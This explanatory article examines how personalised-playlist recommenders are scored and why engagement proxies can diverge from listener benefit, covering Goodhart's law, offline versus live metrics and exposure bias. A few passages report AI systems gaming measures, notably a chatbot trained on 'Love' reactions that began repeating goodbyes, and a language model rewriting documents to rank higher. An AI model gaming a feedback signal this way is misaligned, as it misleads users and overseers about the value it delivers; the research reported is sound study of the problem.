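# When recommender metrics and listener outcomes diverge: the case of personalised playlists

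## How is a personalised playlist made and scored?

A personalised playlist is a list of tracks that a music streaming service compiles automatically for one listener. Software called a recommender system picks the tracks, using what it has learned from records of what this listener and many others have played, skipped and saved. Spotify fills playlists this way, Deezer has Daily Mix, and Yandex Music has a continuous stream called My Vibe. The people who build these systems train and judge them on things they can count, and rarely measure whether the listener is better off.

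Suppose a listener starts the same personalised playlist every morning while she makes breakfast. After a few months she finds it stale because it keeps repeating songs she liked in the autumn. But her hands are wet and her phone is in the next room, so she lets it play. The service's figures for her improve, since she plays more minutes than she did in the autumn, skips less and listens every day. Those figures are a *proxy*, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for the outcome one cares about. Here that outcome is *listener benefit*, or how much better off she is for having heard the playlist, by her own considered judgement. Following a playlist from the catalogue to her kitchen and back helps show how the two can diverge.

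### How the tracks get chosen

*Current Challenges and Visions in Music Recommender Systems Research* (Schedl, Zamani and colleagues, 2017) puts the size of commercial catalogues at tens of millions of tracks, too many to evaluate individually each time a listener presses play. A service therefore begins by gathering candidates, a much smaller pool of tracks to evaluate more closely. *Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tomasi, Cauteruccio and colleagues, 2023) describes a Spotify system in which the listener first chooses a broad category, such as indie pop, and the pool consists of tracks that already carry that label. Yandex Music's production system has more than 15 separate candidate generators, according to the *Sona Technical Report* (2026), in which the company's engineers present a single model meant to replace the whole system.

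The service then predicts how the listener would react to each candidate. Tomasi and colleagues trained a model of listener behaviour to predict whether she will finish the track, whether she will skip it, and whether she will play it for longer than a set number of seconds. The Yandex engineers rank reactions from best to worst as like, play, skip and dislike. They train their ranking model on pairs of neighbouring tracks that drew different reactions, so that it learns to give the better-received track the higher score. A play or a skip is an *implicit signal*, which is behaviour that the service treats as a sign of preference without asking the listener. This interpretation can be wrong, because people sometimes skip songs they love.

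Such a model makes several forecasts for each track, so someone has to decide how much each one counts. The Yandex engineers tried three settings in an *A/B test*, an experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions of a service and compares them. Each setting went to 5 percent of users on smart speakers. With no separate weight on likes, the number of likes did not change by a statistically significant amount. With some weight it rose 6.6 percent, and with double that weight it rose 11.9 percent. The number of active users rose by a similar amount under all three settings (1.5, 1.8 and 1.5 percent respectively).

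The obvious way to turn scores into a playlist is to sort the tracks from highest to lowest, but this can go wrong because people hear a playlist as a whole. Tomasi and colleagues give the example of a list with the highest predicted ratings that mixes children's songs with music for adults. Checking every possible list is impractical, since drawing 30 tracks in order from a pool of 1,000 allows roughly 10<sup>89</sup> of them. Their program instead adds one track at a time, taking into account the predicted reactions to the tracks already chosen. *An Analysis of Approaches Taken in the ACM RecSys Challenge 2018* (Zamani, Schedl and colleagues, 2018) cites research that found little evidence that listeners care about the exact order, though the overall selection and the transitions between songs do seem to matter.

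A service can also order tracks to serve aims other than the listener's taste. *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a test on about a million users that re-ranked 600,000 personalised playlists to give a designated part of the catalogue a larger share of streams. The method raised that share by 5.4 percent without reducing total minutes played, and the skip rate rose by 0.16 percent.

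Finally, the service logs what the listener does, and the log becomes training data. In the Yandex set-up, the software collects a session's events over a 15-minute window, trains on them, and sends an updated model to the live service every 10 minutes. The median delay between an event and a live model trained on it is 45 minutes. The log holds reactions only to tracks that an earlier system chose to show, a limitation researchers call *exposure bias*. It also includes times when the listener wasn't paying attention, and Schedl and colleagues warned that a system may then mistake a failure to skip for approval. On the Yandex ladder, the stale song left playing in the kitchen would count as a play, one rung above a skip.

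### Scores computed on past data

Before any listener hears the result, engineers usually compute an *offline metric*, a score based on past data alone. A common method is to hide part of the data and test whether the system can predict it. The 2018 RecSys Challenge, an annual contest in recommender research, used this method. Spotify released a million playlists that its users had made. The organisers took a separate 10,000 playlists, held back some of the tracks, and asked each team for 500 guesses per playlist, best guess first. A guess counted as relevant if it was one of the missing tracks.

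The simplest score is the *hit rate*, the share of test cases in which at least one relevant track appears in the first *k* places. *Recall* is the share of the relevant tracks that appear there. With eight weeks of training data, the part of the Yandex model that selects candidate tracks reached a recall of 0.25 for the first 10 places and 0.89 for the first 1,000. The ranking step exists because getting the right song into a large pool is far easier than getting it to the top.

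Neither hit rate nor recall depends on where within those *k* places a track stands. *Normalised discounted cumulative gain*, or NDCG, does. The formula, as *Automatic playlist continuation using a hybrid recommender system* (2019) gives it, awards 1 point for a relevant track in first place and 1/log₂(*i* + 1) points for a relevant track in any later place *i*, so the reward shrinks down the list. The sum is the discounted cumulative gain (DCG). Dividing it by the DCG of the best possible order gives the NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a list has five tracks, and the only two relevant ones stand in places 1 and 4:

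- DCG = 1 + 1/log₂5 = 1 + 0.431 = 1.431
- ideal DCG, with the two tracks in places 1 and 2 = 1 + 1/log₂3 = 1 + 0.631 = 1.631
- NDCG = 1.431 / 1.631 ≈ 0.88

Moving the same two tracks to places 4 and 5 lowers the NDCG to 0.50, while hit rate and recall over the five places stay at 1.

Zamani and colleagues report that the winning team in the 2018 contest averaged an NDCG of 0.39. The team scored 0.20 when given only a playlist's title and 0.38 when given the title and the first five tracks. All these scores measure agreement with people's past choices, so a song that the playlist's maker would have loved but had never come across counts as a miss.

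### Scores from live listening

An *online metric* measures how real listeners behave when they receive the recommendations. Services count streams (tracks played), skips, minutes and likes, and compare them between the groups in an A/B test. These are all measures of *engagement*, meaning recorded use of the service. The measure can vary even within one test. *Multi-Modal Causal Disentanglement for Multi-Domain Sequential Audio Recommendation* (2026) reports a two-week test on NetEase Cloud Music, a Chinese service. The test used average listening time per session for songs and podcasts, but like rate for playlists, which is the proportion of displayed playlists that users added to their favourites. The like rate rose 3.0 percent, though a user can add a playlist to their favourites and never open it again.

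*Retention*, the share of users who are still using the service after a given time, takes longer to measure. The main test of Yandex's new model lasted seven days, with 15 percent of users in each group. Active users rose 4.5 percent, listening time 6.3 percent and likes 11.4 percent. The engineers are delaying a full launch until they can run a test over several months, and they noticed that the new model draws on less of the catalogue than the old system did. They say that familiar tracks reliably keep people listening, while the benefit of discovering new favourites takes longer to appear. A week is therefore long enough to measure the effect of familiar tracks, but probably too short to measure much of the value of new favourites.

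### What stands in for what

An offline score is a proxy for engagement, engagement for retention, and retention for listener benefit. Each proxy can diverge from what it is meant to measure.

The gap between offline scores and engagement is easy to document because services measure both. In *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) tested a new version of the model that ranks tracks for personalised playlists on Spotify. It scored about as well offline as the version in use, but substantially increased engagement when tested with millions of listeners. Tomasi and colleagues, however, found that results from their simulated listening sessions correlated strongly with results from live tests.

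Schultzberg, a data scientist at Spotify, writes in *When Proxy Metrics Break* that the company's real goal is often long-term retention, but teams use short-term signals such as likes as proxies because they can't wait months for every result. Schultzberg has seen changes raise such a signal by 20 percent but barely move the long-term measure. The post gives no data for these cases, so it is evidence that engagement and retention can diverge, but it doesn't show how often they do.

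Engagement can also rise while the music stays the same. Delcluze, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *Music Playlist Captioning at Scale with Large Language Models*, report that engagement with Deezer's Daily Mix rose significantly when the service gave the playlists new captions and left the recommendations unchanged. The captions may have helped people find the right playlist for the moment, which would be a real benefit, or they may only have made the playlists look more attractive. The engagement figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

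Retention measures only whether people keep subscribing. They may stay because the music brightens their day, because moving their saved songs is a nuisance, or because the whole family shares one bill.

People also disagree about what the benefit of music is. Schedl and colleagues cite psychological research that reduced 129 uses of music to three purposes: self-awareness, closeness to other people, and the regulation of arousal and mood. These purposes can conflict, even within a single morning. A song that cheers a listener up may be one she has heard two hundred times, and a track that only puzzles her today may be next year's favourite. Some listeners state an aim, such as getting to know jazz, and then play what they always play. Other services have chosen a single measure of benefit. The company LUCID, whose clinical and wellness apps supplied the data for *Affective Music Recommendation*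 (2026), records users' mood before and after a session. Of 8,784 sessions with a reading beforehand, only 5,319 also had one afterwards, so even this more direct measure misses about four in ten of those sessions. Defining benefit by the listener's own considered judgement lets her decide how to weigh pleasure, discovery and mood, but a log of plays and skips does not contain that judgement.

### Goodhart's law

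*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. It began in monetary policy. In his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), the economist Charles Goodhart recalls work at the Bank of England around 1970 that had found a stable relation between the money supply, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending in 1971, since a stable relation would let it control the money supply through interest rates alone. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits. Broad money grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart thought the reform itself explained much of the growth, because banks could now compete for deposits and offered much more attractive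 interest to get them.

The relation for narrow money, meanwhile, held up. Goodhart noticed that across developed countries, the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He generalised this in a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia, writing that a statistical regularity will collapse when a government relies on it for control.

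The best-known wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in 1997, adapting a line by Keith Hoskin, in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper about audit in British universities. Goodhart's own version is less catchy but a little more exact. It describes a relation between two quantities that held while economists merely observed it and broke down when the Bank used it to guide policy. That fits playlists better, because when minutes played become the target, the count stays accurate but its relation to whether the listener comes back next year, or is glad to have listened, can break down.

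## Why does a measure get worse when a system is built to raise it?

Goodhart's law describes this breakdown but doesn't explain it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can cause it. Selecting the highest scores also selects for errors that happen to inflate them (*regressional*). Extreme scores can lie outside the range where the measure tracked the goal (*extremal*). An intervention can raise the measure without affecting whatever made it informative (*causal*). Other people can exploit the measure for their own aims (*adversarial*). These mechanisms often occur together, but some do far more damage than others, and a fix for one may not work against another.

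### Lucky errors at the top of the list

Suppose every track in a pool has a true value for a given listener, and the service sees only a proxy:

proxy = value + error

Suppose value and error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy, their sum, then has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the track with the highest proxy score in a pool of 1,000 scores about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6 on average. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of any score is value and half is error. The chosen track therefore has an average value to the listener of about 2.3, while the most valuable track in the pool averages about 3.2.

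| Tracks in the pool | Winner's proxy score | Winner's expected value | Value of the truly best track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

As the pool grows, the winning track's score increasingly overstates its value, and the track falls further short of the best one. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental Goodhart effect because it affects every inexact measure. In this simple form, the listener still gains from the selection, because the winning track's expected value rises as the pool grows, even though the score is half noise.

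A team that reports the winner's own score as the expected benefit promises twice what listeners will get. Statisticians call this error the winner's curse. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, sampled 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* and found that all but two estimated the benefits of a decision rule with a method that can inflate them in this way.

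*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, suggests that the regressional mechanism is the easiest to beat, by using Bayes' rule. In practice, this means shrinking each score towards the average, with noisier scores shrunk more. Here every score would be halved, which corrects the forecasts but leaves the order of the tracks, and so the playlist, unchanged. Shrinking changes the order only when some scores are noisier than others. For example, a new track that scores 3.0 on a handful of plays, with an error variance of 3, has an expected value of 3.0/(1 + 3) = 0.75. An older track that scores 2.0 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 2.0/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6, so it should come first.

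### Rare but enormous errors

This arithmetic assumes that errors follow a bell curve, under which very large errors almost never happen. Some quantities have *heavy tails*, meaning extreme values occur far more often than a bell curve predicts. Errors in play counts might well have heavy tails, since occasionally someone falls asleep with a song on repeat or a café leaves one playing all day.

In a rough illustration with the same set-up, each track also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accidental 20-point bonus to its score. A pool of 100 tracks usually has no track with the bonus, and the winner's expected value to the listener is about 1.6. A pool of 1,000 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one, and a track with the bonus wins regardless of its value. The winner's expected value drops to about 1.0, so the listener is worse off when the system chooses from ten times as many tracks.

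El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove a general version of Goodhart's law in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They call the law weak when optimising the measure further doesn't help the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. If the errors in the measure are normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers fades extremely slowly. If the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, selecting more strictly on the measure first raises the expected value of the goal, then lowers it sharply to what a random pick would give.

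When errors follow a power law, those that exceed a given size do so by an average amount proportional to that size. A poor track needs a larger error than a good one to reach the same cut-off score, so the poor tracks that reach it tend to land further above it and fill the very top of the list. If value has the heavier tail instead, as it might if listeners love a few songs far more than the rest, the highest scores are the most trustworthy.

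Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) reach a similar conclusion about training language models in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If errors are light-tailed and independent of value, and value has no upper limit, stricter selection keeps raising expected value without limit. If errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than value, the expected value of what is selected falls back to the average before selection as the cut-off rises. They warn that errors don't seem to be independent of value in practice. Neither paper measured the errors of a music service, so how heavy the tails are in playlist data remains a guess. A cap is still a simple precaution. If a service counts at most one play of a song per listener per day, one listener can't push a song to the top by repeating it all night.

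El-Mhamdi and Hoang also built a toy recommender with a feedback loop. The simulated user's taste drifts towards whatever she has already seen, and the designers' measure underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, the measure and the goal were strongly correlated, at 0.8. Yet the setting with the best measure scored 986 on the goal, when 56,539 was possible. The gap is this large partly because the scoring formula gives up to 100,000 points for an exact match with the user's taste and only about 100 for a miss of 0.1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present the example as suggestive rather than compelling, which seems right.

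### Beyond the familiar range

In the examples with independent errors, the same rule linked score and value for every track. The extremal mechanism covers cases where the rule is different at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. A simple model may fit ordinary cases but fail beyond them, or a different process may take over.

Repetition could work in the first way. Suppose that hearing a favourite song *r* times a month brings a benefit of *r* − 0.05*r*². One, two and three hearings bring 0.95, 1.80 and 2.55, which is nearly a straight line. A service with data only from that range could reasonably fit a line and forecast a benefit of about 16 from twenty hearings, but the true benefit would be zero. The listener in the kitchen, whose playlist keeps repeating the songs she liked in the autumn, has passed the point where another hearing does her any good.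 Schultzberg raises a similar possibility about likes at Spotify, which may improve retention at first but make no further difference once a user has liked hundreds of songs.

Minutes played could fail in the second way. During the day they may track enjoyment fairly well, but a ranking by minutes alone will eventually favour sounds that people leave on while they sleep. Something close to this happened with podcasts. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify could ban white noise podcasts to boost annual profit* (2023), citing Bloomberg, reports that the company's algorithm favoured "talk" over music and inadvertently promoted podcasts of rain, waves and static. By January 2023, these accounted for 3 million listening hours a day. Spotify considered removing them from the talk feed, which it estimated would raise annual profit by $38 million, but a spokesperson said the proposal did not go ahead.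 The case shows listening hours diverging from what the company wanted from podcasts, but it isn't evidence that listeners lost out, since white noise may be just what a poor sleeper needs.

*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failures to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as a system pushes further. A service can estimate the noise in its scores from ordinary listening, but that listening includes few cases of a track being repeated for the twentieth time.

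### Raising the measure without its cause

Selection alone can produce the failures above. A service can also intervene by changing what listeners see and do, which introduces the causal mechanism.

Take a service on which half of the listeners save at least one track from their playlist. Of these savers, 80 percent are still using the service some months later, and of the others 60 percent, so overall retention is 70 percent. A team then makes the save button brighter, and 60 percent of listeners save something. The number of savers has risen by a fifth. Applying the old return rates to the new shares gives a forecast of 72 percent:

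0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 60% = 72%

But perhaps nothing about the extra listeners has changed except that they pressed a button. If they still behave like non-savers, the sum is different:

0.5 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% + 0.4 × 60% = 70%

Retention has not changed. Only 77 percent of savers now return, because the group includes people whose save meant little. The measure has therefore become less informative even though it rose.

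The share of savers is 60 percent in each of the following cases, but overall retention depends on what saving a song does for the new savers. If it makes the song easier to find again and raises their return rate to 70 percent, overall retention reaches 71 percent. If unwanted songs clutter their libraries and their return rate drops to 50 percent, overall retention falls to 69 percent. If the team had instead improved the recommendations, so that the same people saved songs they loved and came to behave like the original savers, the forecast of 72 percent would have been correct.

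Schultzberg saw the same pattern at Spotify, where changes raised a proxy by 20 percent but barely moved the long-term measure. Schultzberg's May 2026 post uses the example of likes, which a team can most obviously increase with bigger buttons, more prominent positions and "nudge" animations. According to Schultzberg, this work takes weeks of engineering time and teaches the team to ask how to get more likes. Still, "barely" could mean a small but worthwhile gain. Schultzberg concedes that optimising a proxy works in principle if the whole effect on retention passes through it, but that is extremely difficult to verify.

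Manheim and Garrabrant call this variety metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher who changes the grades. A less obvious variety arises when a third factor affects both the proxy and the outcome. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, a summary of a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) point out that people with more free time both use a service more now and are more likely to stay. Autoplay can increase how long someone listens without giving her more free time. One participant described how a team might find that activity after 7 days predicts activity after 60, and then send everyone a notification every 7 days. The notifications would raise the early figure, but it would no longer predict later activity.

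### Other people's aims

The adversarial mechanism needs someone else with a stake in the score, such as a musician who shortens a song because completed plays count. That person may use any of the other mechanisms to raise the score. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with text rather than music. A language model rewrote documents over 20 rounds to make them resemble the top-ranked ones. The link between that resemblance and independently judged quality weakened in all six subject areas, though average quality hardly changed in several.

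People who work for the service can also have a stake in raising the measure. Schultzberg notes that companies often evaluate teams on quarterly figures, so a team may get credit for raising a proxy and move on to other work before the retention data arrive. Models of customer lifetime value, which forecast a user's long-term worth from short-term signals, make this worse. If such a model weights likes heavily, a feature that brings in more likes raises the forecast whether or not users stay longer. This can happen without anyone cheating, since the team may not even know that the formula includes likes.

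### A play counts as one play

A proxy can also mislead because it doesn't measure how much something matters. A song the listener finds pleasant enough and the best song she has heard all year each count as one play. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a service that optimises such a count.

In each round, the service shows a user two items, each either popular or niche. She takes one of them or neither, whichever is worth most to her at that moment. The worth of an option is a base value plus random variation. Popular items have the same base value for everyone, which is 1 in the main calculations, and taking neither has a base value of 0. For niche items, a small fraction *p* of users have a base value of (1 − *p*)/*p*, and everyone else has −1. If *p* is 1 in 200, one user values niche items at 199 and the other 199 users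 value them at −1, so the average is zero. Engagement is the number of rounds in which the user takes an item, and utility is the total worth of the options she takes. Both totals give later rounds less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a round 100 steps ahead counts 37 percent as much as the current one.

Besbes and colleagues prove that if *p* is small enough, never showing a niche item maximises engagement. Under their formulas, a user who sees two popular items takes one in 84 percent of rounds. If one of the two is niche, that rate falls to 76 percent for most users but rises to almost 100 percent for a niche lover. Because the rate can't exceed 100 percent, a count of items taken can show only a modest gain for her, although her utility has risen enormously.

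Their remedy, called PEAR, starts by showing each user one popular and one niche item. After every choice it updates the probability that she is a niche lover, and it switches to two popular items once that probability falls below its starting value. When niche lovers are very rare, one refusal of the niche item is enough to trigger the switch, since a niche lover would almost never refuse it. By their formulas, everyone else then sees the niche item for an average of 1.1 rounds. The table compares PEAR with the policy that maximises engagement, in the limit of very small *p*.

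| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the present round counts) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a service that ranks purely on engagement gets about 0.1 percent more engagement than one that uses PEAR, but delivers about 35 percent less utility.

This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. All of the gain goes to the niche lovers, and their combined contribution stays close to 1 per round however few they are, because a smaller *p* comes with a larger value for each of them. The typical user gains nothing and gets a round of something she dislikes. The conflict with engagement also depends on niche lovers being very rare. At a discount factor of 0.99, the formulas imply that once they number more than about 6 in 1,000, finding them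 raises engagement too, and the conflict disappears. The 53 percent figure therefore doesn't estimate what a real service is losing. The argument that play counts can't measure strong feeling, and that a short trial can find it with little downside, is more robust.

Besbes and colleagues also tested DICE, a simpler policy that doesn't need to know how tastes are distributed. It shows a mixture for a fixed number of rounds, then only the type the user chose more often. When tastes were spread more smoothly and few users liked niche items, a patient service still gained much utility for a small loss of engagement. The model leaves out changes in taste and the possibility that people tire of what they hear, as happened in the kitchen.

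Trials also burden the listener more in a playlist than in the model. In the model, a popular item always appears beside the niche one, so a user who dislikes the niche item can choose the other. A playlist plays one track at a time, so a listener who dislikes a track has to skip it, or sit through it if her hands aren't free. If she sits through it, the log records a play, and a policy like DICE would count that as evidence that she wants more.

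### When raising the proxy still helps

Evidence from live experiments suggests that these failures aren't the norm. Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop where most participants thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and harm in the long run, or the reverse. They also cite a review of 200 A/B tests at Netflix in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time. Microsoft's researchers found no experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

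The exceptions are mostly in a few areas, including pricing, games that press players for money, and changes to the quality or relevance of content. When Facebook began to send only relevant notifications, for instance, time spent on the service fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group. A playlist recommender's job is to choose relevant content, so the 95 percent figure may be too high for music. The participants also say that systematic public evidence is scarce, and that companies usually end tests with very large effects early, which leaves those effects out of the long-run record. The long-run outcomes in these studies are measures of business success or use of the service, so agreement between results at two weeks and two months does not show that people were glad to have watched or listened.

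A proxy can be a better guide than the outcome it stands for if the outcome is noisy. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, analysed 15 tests at Netflix with 50 treatment groups in total. The outcome was plays, and the proxy was clicks, which come before plays. About 60 percent of the groups showed a statistically significant effect on clicks, and only about 25 percent showed one on plays. The two effects were strongly related. Chou estimates that launching whatever significantly raised clicks would bring more plays than launching whatever significantly raised plays, at every test size in the data. A blend of the two does better still. The best blend gives clicks 52 percent of the weight with 5 million users per group, but only about 10 percent with 25 million, because plays are easier to measure in a large test.

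That result assumes that new tests resemble the old ones. It would not hold if a team set out to raise clicks for their own sake, as the brighter button raised saves. Choosing a proxy also involves a trade-off. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports that the more sensitive a proxy is in the short term, the worse it detects changes in the long-term outcome.

The effect also depends on how strongly a system is trained to raise the measure. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes an experiment in which engineers trained a chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions from its users. Messages that had earned them often contained phrases like "bye, sending love!", presumably because people react warmly at the end of a good conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2.0 percent under moderate training and 2.8 percent under aggressive training.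 Only the aggressively trained version began to say goodbye repeatedly. The engineers found that they could limit the problem, but not eliminate it, by testing different weights for the reaction signal. Yandex's test of three weights on likes suggests something similar for music, since doubling the weight produced more likes but no more active users.

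## Why do gains on past data often vanish when real listeners hear the playlist?

An offline test scores a new ranker on a log of what people did with the old ranker's playlists. The new ranker will make different playlists, and the log contains little about how people would react to them.

### What a log leaves out

A listener's log may hold months of reactions to songs she liked in the autumn but none to a jazz record she would love, because no playlist has ever included it. An offline test would then count a miss if a new model ranked that record first, and a hit if it ranked an autumn song first. This exposure bias favours whichever new model most resembles the model that chose the past playlists.

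*Empirical Analysis of Session-Based Recommendation Algorithms* (Ludewig, Mauro and colleagues, 2019) warns that some listening sequences in data from Last.fm, a music site with an automatic radio function, may simply be what the radio played after a starting track. A model that accurately predicts the next track may then have learned the radio's rules but little about listeners.

A recommender that learns from plays of its own playlists can also make an error permanent. Suppose 50 percent of listeners finish song A, which the service knows from thousands of plays, and 60 percent would finish song B, which is new. The service tries B on ten people. There is a 17 percent chance that four or fewer of them finish it. If that happens, B's completion rate falls below A's, and a system that always plays the higher-scoring song never plays B again. Songs the service overrates keep getting new plays,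 which bring their scores down, but songs it underrates get no new plays to correct their scores. An offline test can't reveal the mistake either, because the log has only ten plays of B.

Recommendations also affect what people choose for themselves. Jannach, Kamehkhosh and Bonnin had people build playlists while showing them recommendations. About two thirds used the recommendations, which also influenced the choices of people who picked none of them. So a handmade playlist, which researchers tend to treat as a record of free choice, may partly reflect a recommender's suggestions.

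Listeners may even act with the recommender in mind. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an experiment with 657 people. The researchers told some participants that their behaviour would determine the music recommended to them at the end, and told the others that it would show only what the general population likes. They concluded that users adapt their behaviour to shape what they will get later. If so, a skip may not mean the same thing under a different recommender.

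Popular songs distort the comparison in a different way. Suppose researchers hide one track in each of 1,000 playlists, and the hidden track is the same hit in 50 of them. A model that recommends this hit to everyone finds the hidden track in 5 percent of playlists without using any information about individual listeners.

Music data also go out of date quickly. Ludewig and colleagues trained about a dozen algorithms on two months of data and tested them over the following ten days, with and without daily retraining. Without retraining, hit rates were 2 to 8 percent lower on a shopping dataset and 18 to 50 percent lower on a music dataset.

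### Scoring tracks one at a time

People hear a playlist as a whole, which would remain a problem even if the log were complete and current. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, describe the traditional task as learning a function *f*(user, item) that gives each item a value, and then recommending the items with the highest values. Such a function values each item separately, so it can't measure whether a list is varied enough. Quadrana, Cremonesi and Jannach (2018), in *Sequence-Aware Recommender Systems*, instead use a function *u*(user, list), which takes the whole ordered list as input and so can account for the transitions between songs.

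A ranker that ignores how one song affects the next can produce a much worse playlist. A listener might finish 90 percent of ballads that open the list or follow an upbeat song, 60 percent of ballads that follow another ballad, and 80 percent of upbeat songs wherever they appear. If the ranker scores each track as an opening song, it fills every place with ballads. A list of ten ballads then gets 0.9 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.3 completed plays on average, while a list that alternates between the two, starting with an upbeat song, gets 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.9 = 8.5.

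How much order matters to real listeners is less clear. Tomasi and colleagues took sessions of 20 tracks from a public Spotify dataset, kept the first five and let different programs reorder the other 15. Their model of listener behaviour predicted 0.98 completed tracks for a random order and 2.46 for the best program's order. But these are only predictions, and research cited by Zamani and colleagues found little evidence that people care about the exact order.

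A skip in a listening log doesn't show whether the listener disliked the song or the transition to it. In *DJ-MC*, Liebman, Saar-Tsechansky and Stone (2014) separated the two in a lab by asking 47 graduate students, after every song, whether they liked the song and whether they liked the transition.

### A tie offline and a gain with listeners

Exposure bias can hide an improvement or exaggerate one. Suppose the old system mostly sent songs from one small label to devoted fans who finish nearly everything. Those songs then have a high completion rate in the log, even though the label isn't the cause. A ranker that favours the label will do well on this log. It will do equally well on the part that engineers set aside for testing, because the old system chose those songs too. In live use, the ranker scores a much wider range of songs and ranks the label's songs too high.

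Felekis and colleagues designed a training method that discourages such shortcuts. It works roughly like this:

1. The ranker turns its data about a track into a list of numbers, and does the same for the listener and the session.
2. A second network, the critic, looks at a track's numbers next to a listener's. It learns to tell real pairs from the log apart from random pairs. It can do this only if the track's numbers contain clues about who received the track.
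3. Training pushes the ranker to predict reactions well and, at the same time, to make the critic fail.
4. The ranker still gets the listener's data as a separate input, so it can still personalise.

In symbols, training seeks a high value of

*I*(*g*(*T*); *Y* | *Z*) − λ · *I*(*g*(*T*); *Z*)

where *g*(*T*) is the track's list of numbers, *Y* the reaction and *Z* the listener. *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term is what the track's numbers add to a forecast that already uses the listener's data. The second is what they give away about the listener. The weight λ needs care, because the features that make people enjoy a song are also linked to who receives it, and too large a penalty removes them as well. Felekis and colleagues advise raising λ from zero only while the ordinary offline score stays close to its starting value.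 In the Spotify model, they estimate, the penalty cut the information about the listener to a fifth or less.

They also tested the method on KuaiRand, a public dataset of video recommendations, where they could control the shortcut. The users and videos were real, but a formula generated the clicks. They then added a meaningless feature to each video. This feature was correlated with the user in the "source" data, as it might be in a log, but assigned at random in the "target" data. The two test sets were otherwise identical. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked video above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Guessing would give 0.5.

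| Training method | AUC, source data | AUC, target data | NDCG of first five, target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranker | 0.7249 | 0.6914 | 0.4501 |
| DCCL, an earlier correction for popularity and conformity | 0.7248 | 0.6912 | 0.4501 |
| Reweighting with the exact probabilities | 0.7079 | 0.7078 | 0.4678 |
| Random reassignment of the feature | 0.7243 | 0.7243 | 0.4717 |
| Felekis and colleagues' method | 0.7218 | 0.7212 | 0.4676 |

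An engineer with only the source data would keep the ordinary ranker, which leads the new method by 0.003 on that data but trails it by 0.030 on the target data. The reweighting and reassignment methods use knowledge of the shortcut that no real service would have, so they are included only for comparison. Because the researchers planted the shortcut themselves, the experiment shows how an offline test can miss a difference, but not how often this happens.

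The live test on Spotify's personalised playlists, which involved millions of users, is more telling. The new ranker had the same capacity as the ranker it was tested against, and the two performed similarly on the usual offline scores. Over two weeks with real listeners, the new ranker brought 0.75 percent more streams (95 percent confidence interval 0.54 to 0.96), 0.61 percent fewer skips (0.47 to 0.74) and 0.50 percent more minutes played (0.27 to 0.73).

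For someone who streams 400 tracks a month from these playlists, that means three more. This is small, but Felekis and colleagues say it is of the same order of magnitude as the gain from the ranker's last complete rebuild. An offline comparison would have given no reason to launch the change. The test doesn't prove that fewer shortcuts caused the gain, since the penalty might also help by reducing overfitting. The theory also assumes that the data include everything that influenced both the old system's choices and the listener's reaction, which the researchers concede is almost certainly untrue at Spotify.

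Often, a model does better on past data but makes no difference with real users. *150 successful machine learning models* (Bernardi et al., 2019) draws lessons from about 150 models at the travel site Booking.com, including that model performance is not the same as business performance. Daily Dose of DS, a website about machine learning, summarises the finding by saying that accuracy gains often failed to improve the business metric. It lists saturation as one reason, meaning that the existing model has already captured most of the available benefit. A new model also can't affect people if it shows them the same things as the old one. If it changes one playlist in ten and raises streams on those by 2 percent, the overall gain is 0.2 percent, which a small test would miss.

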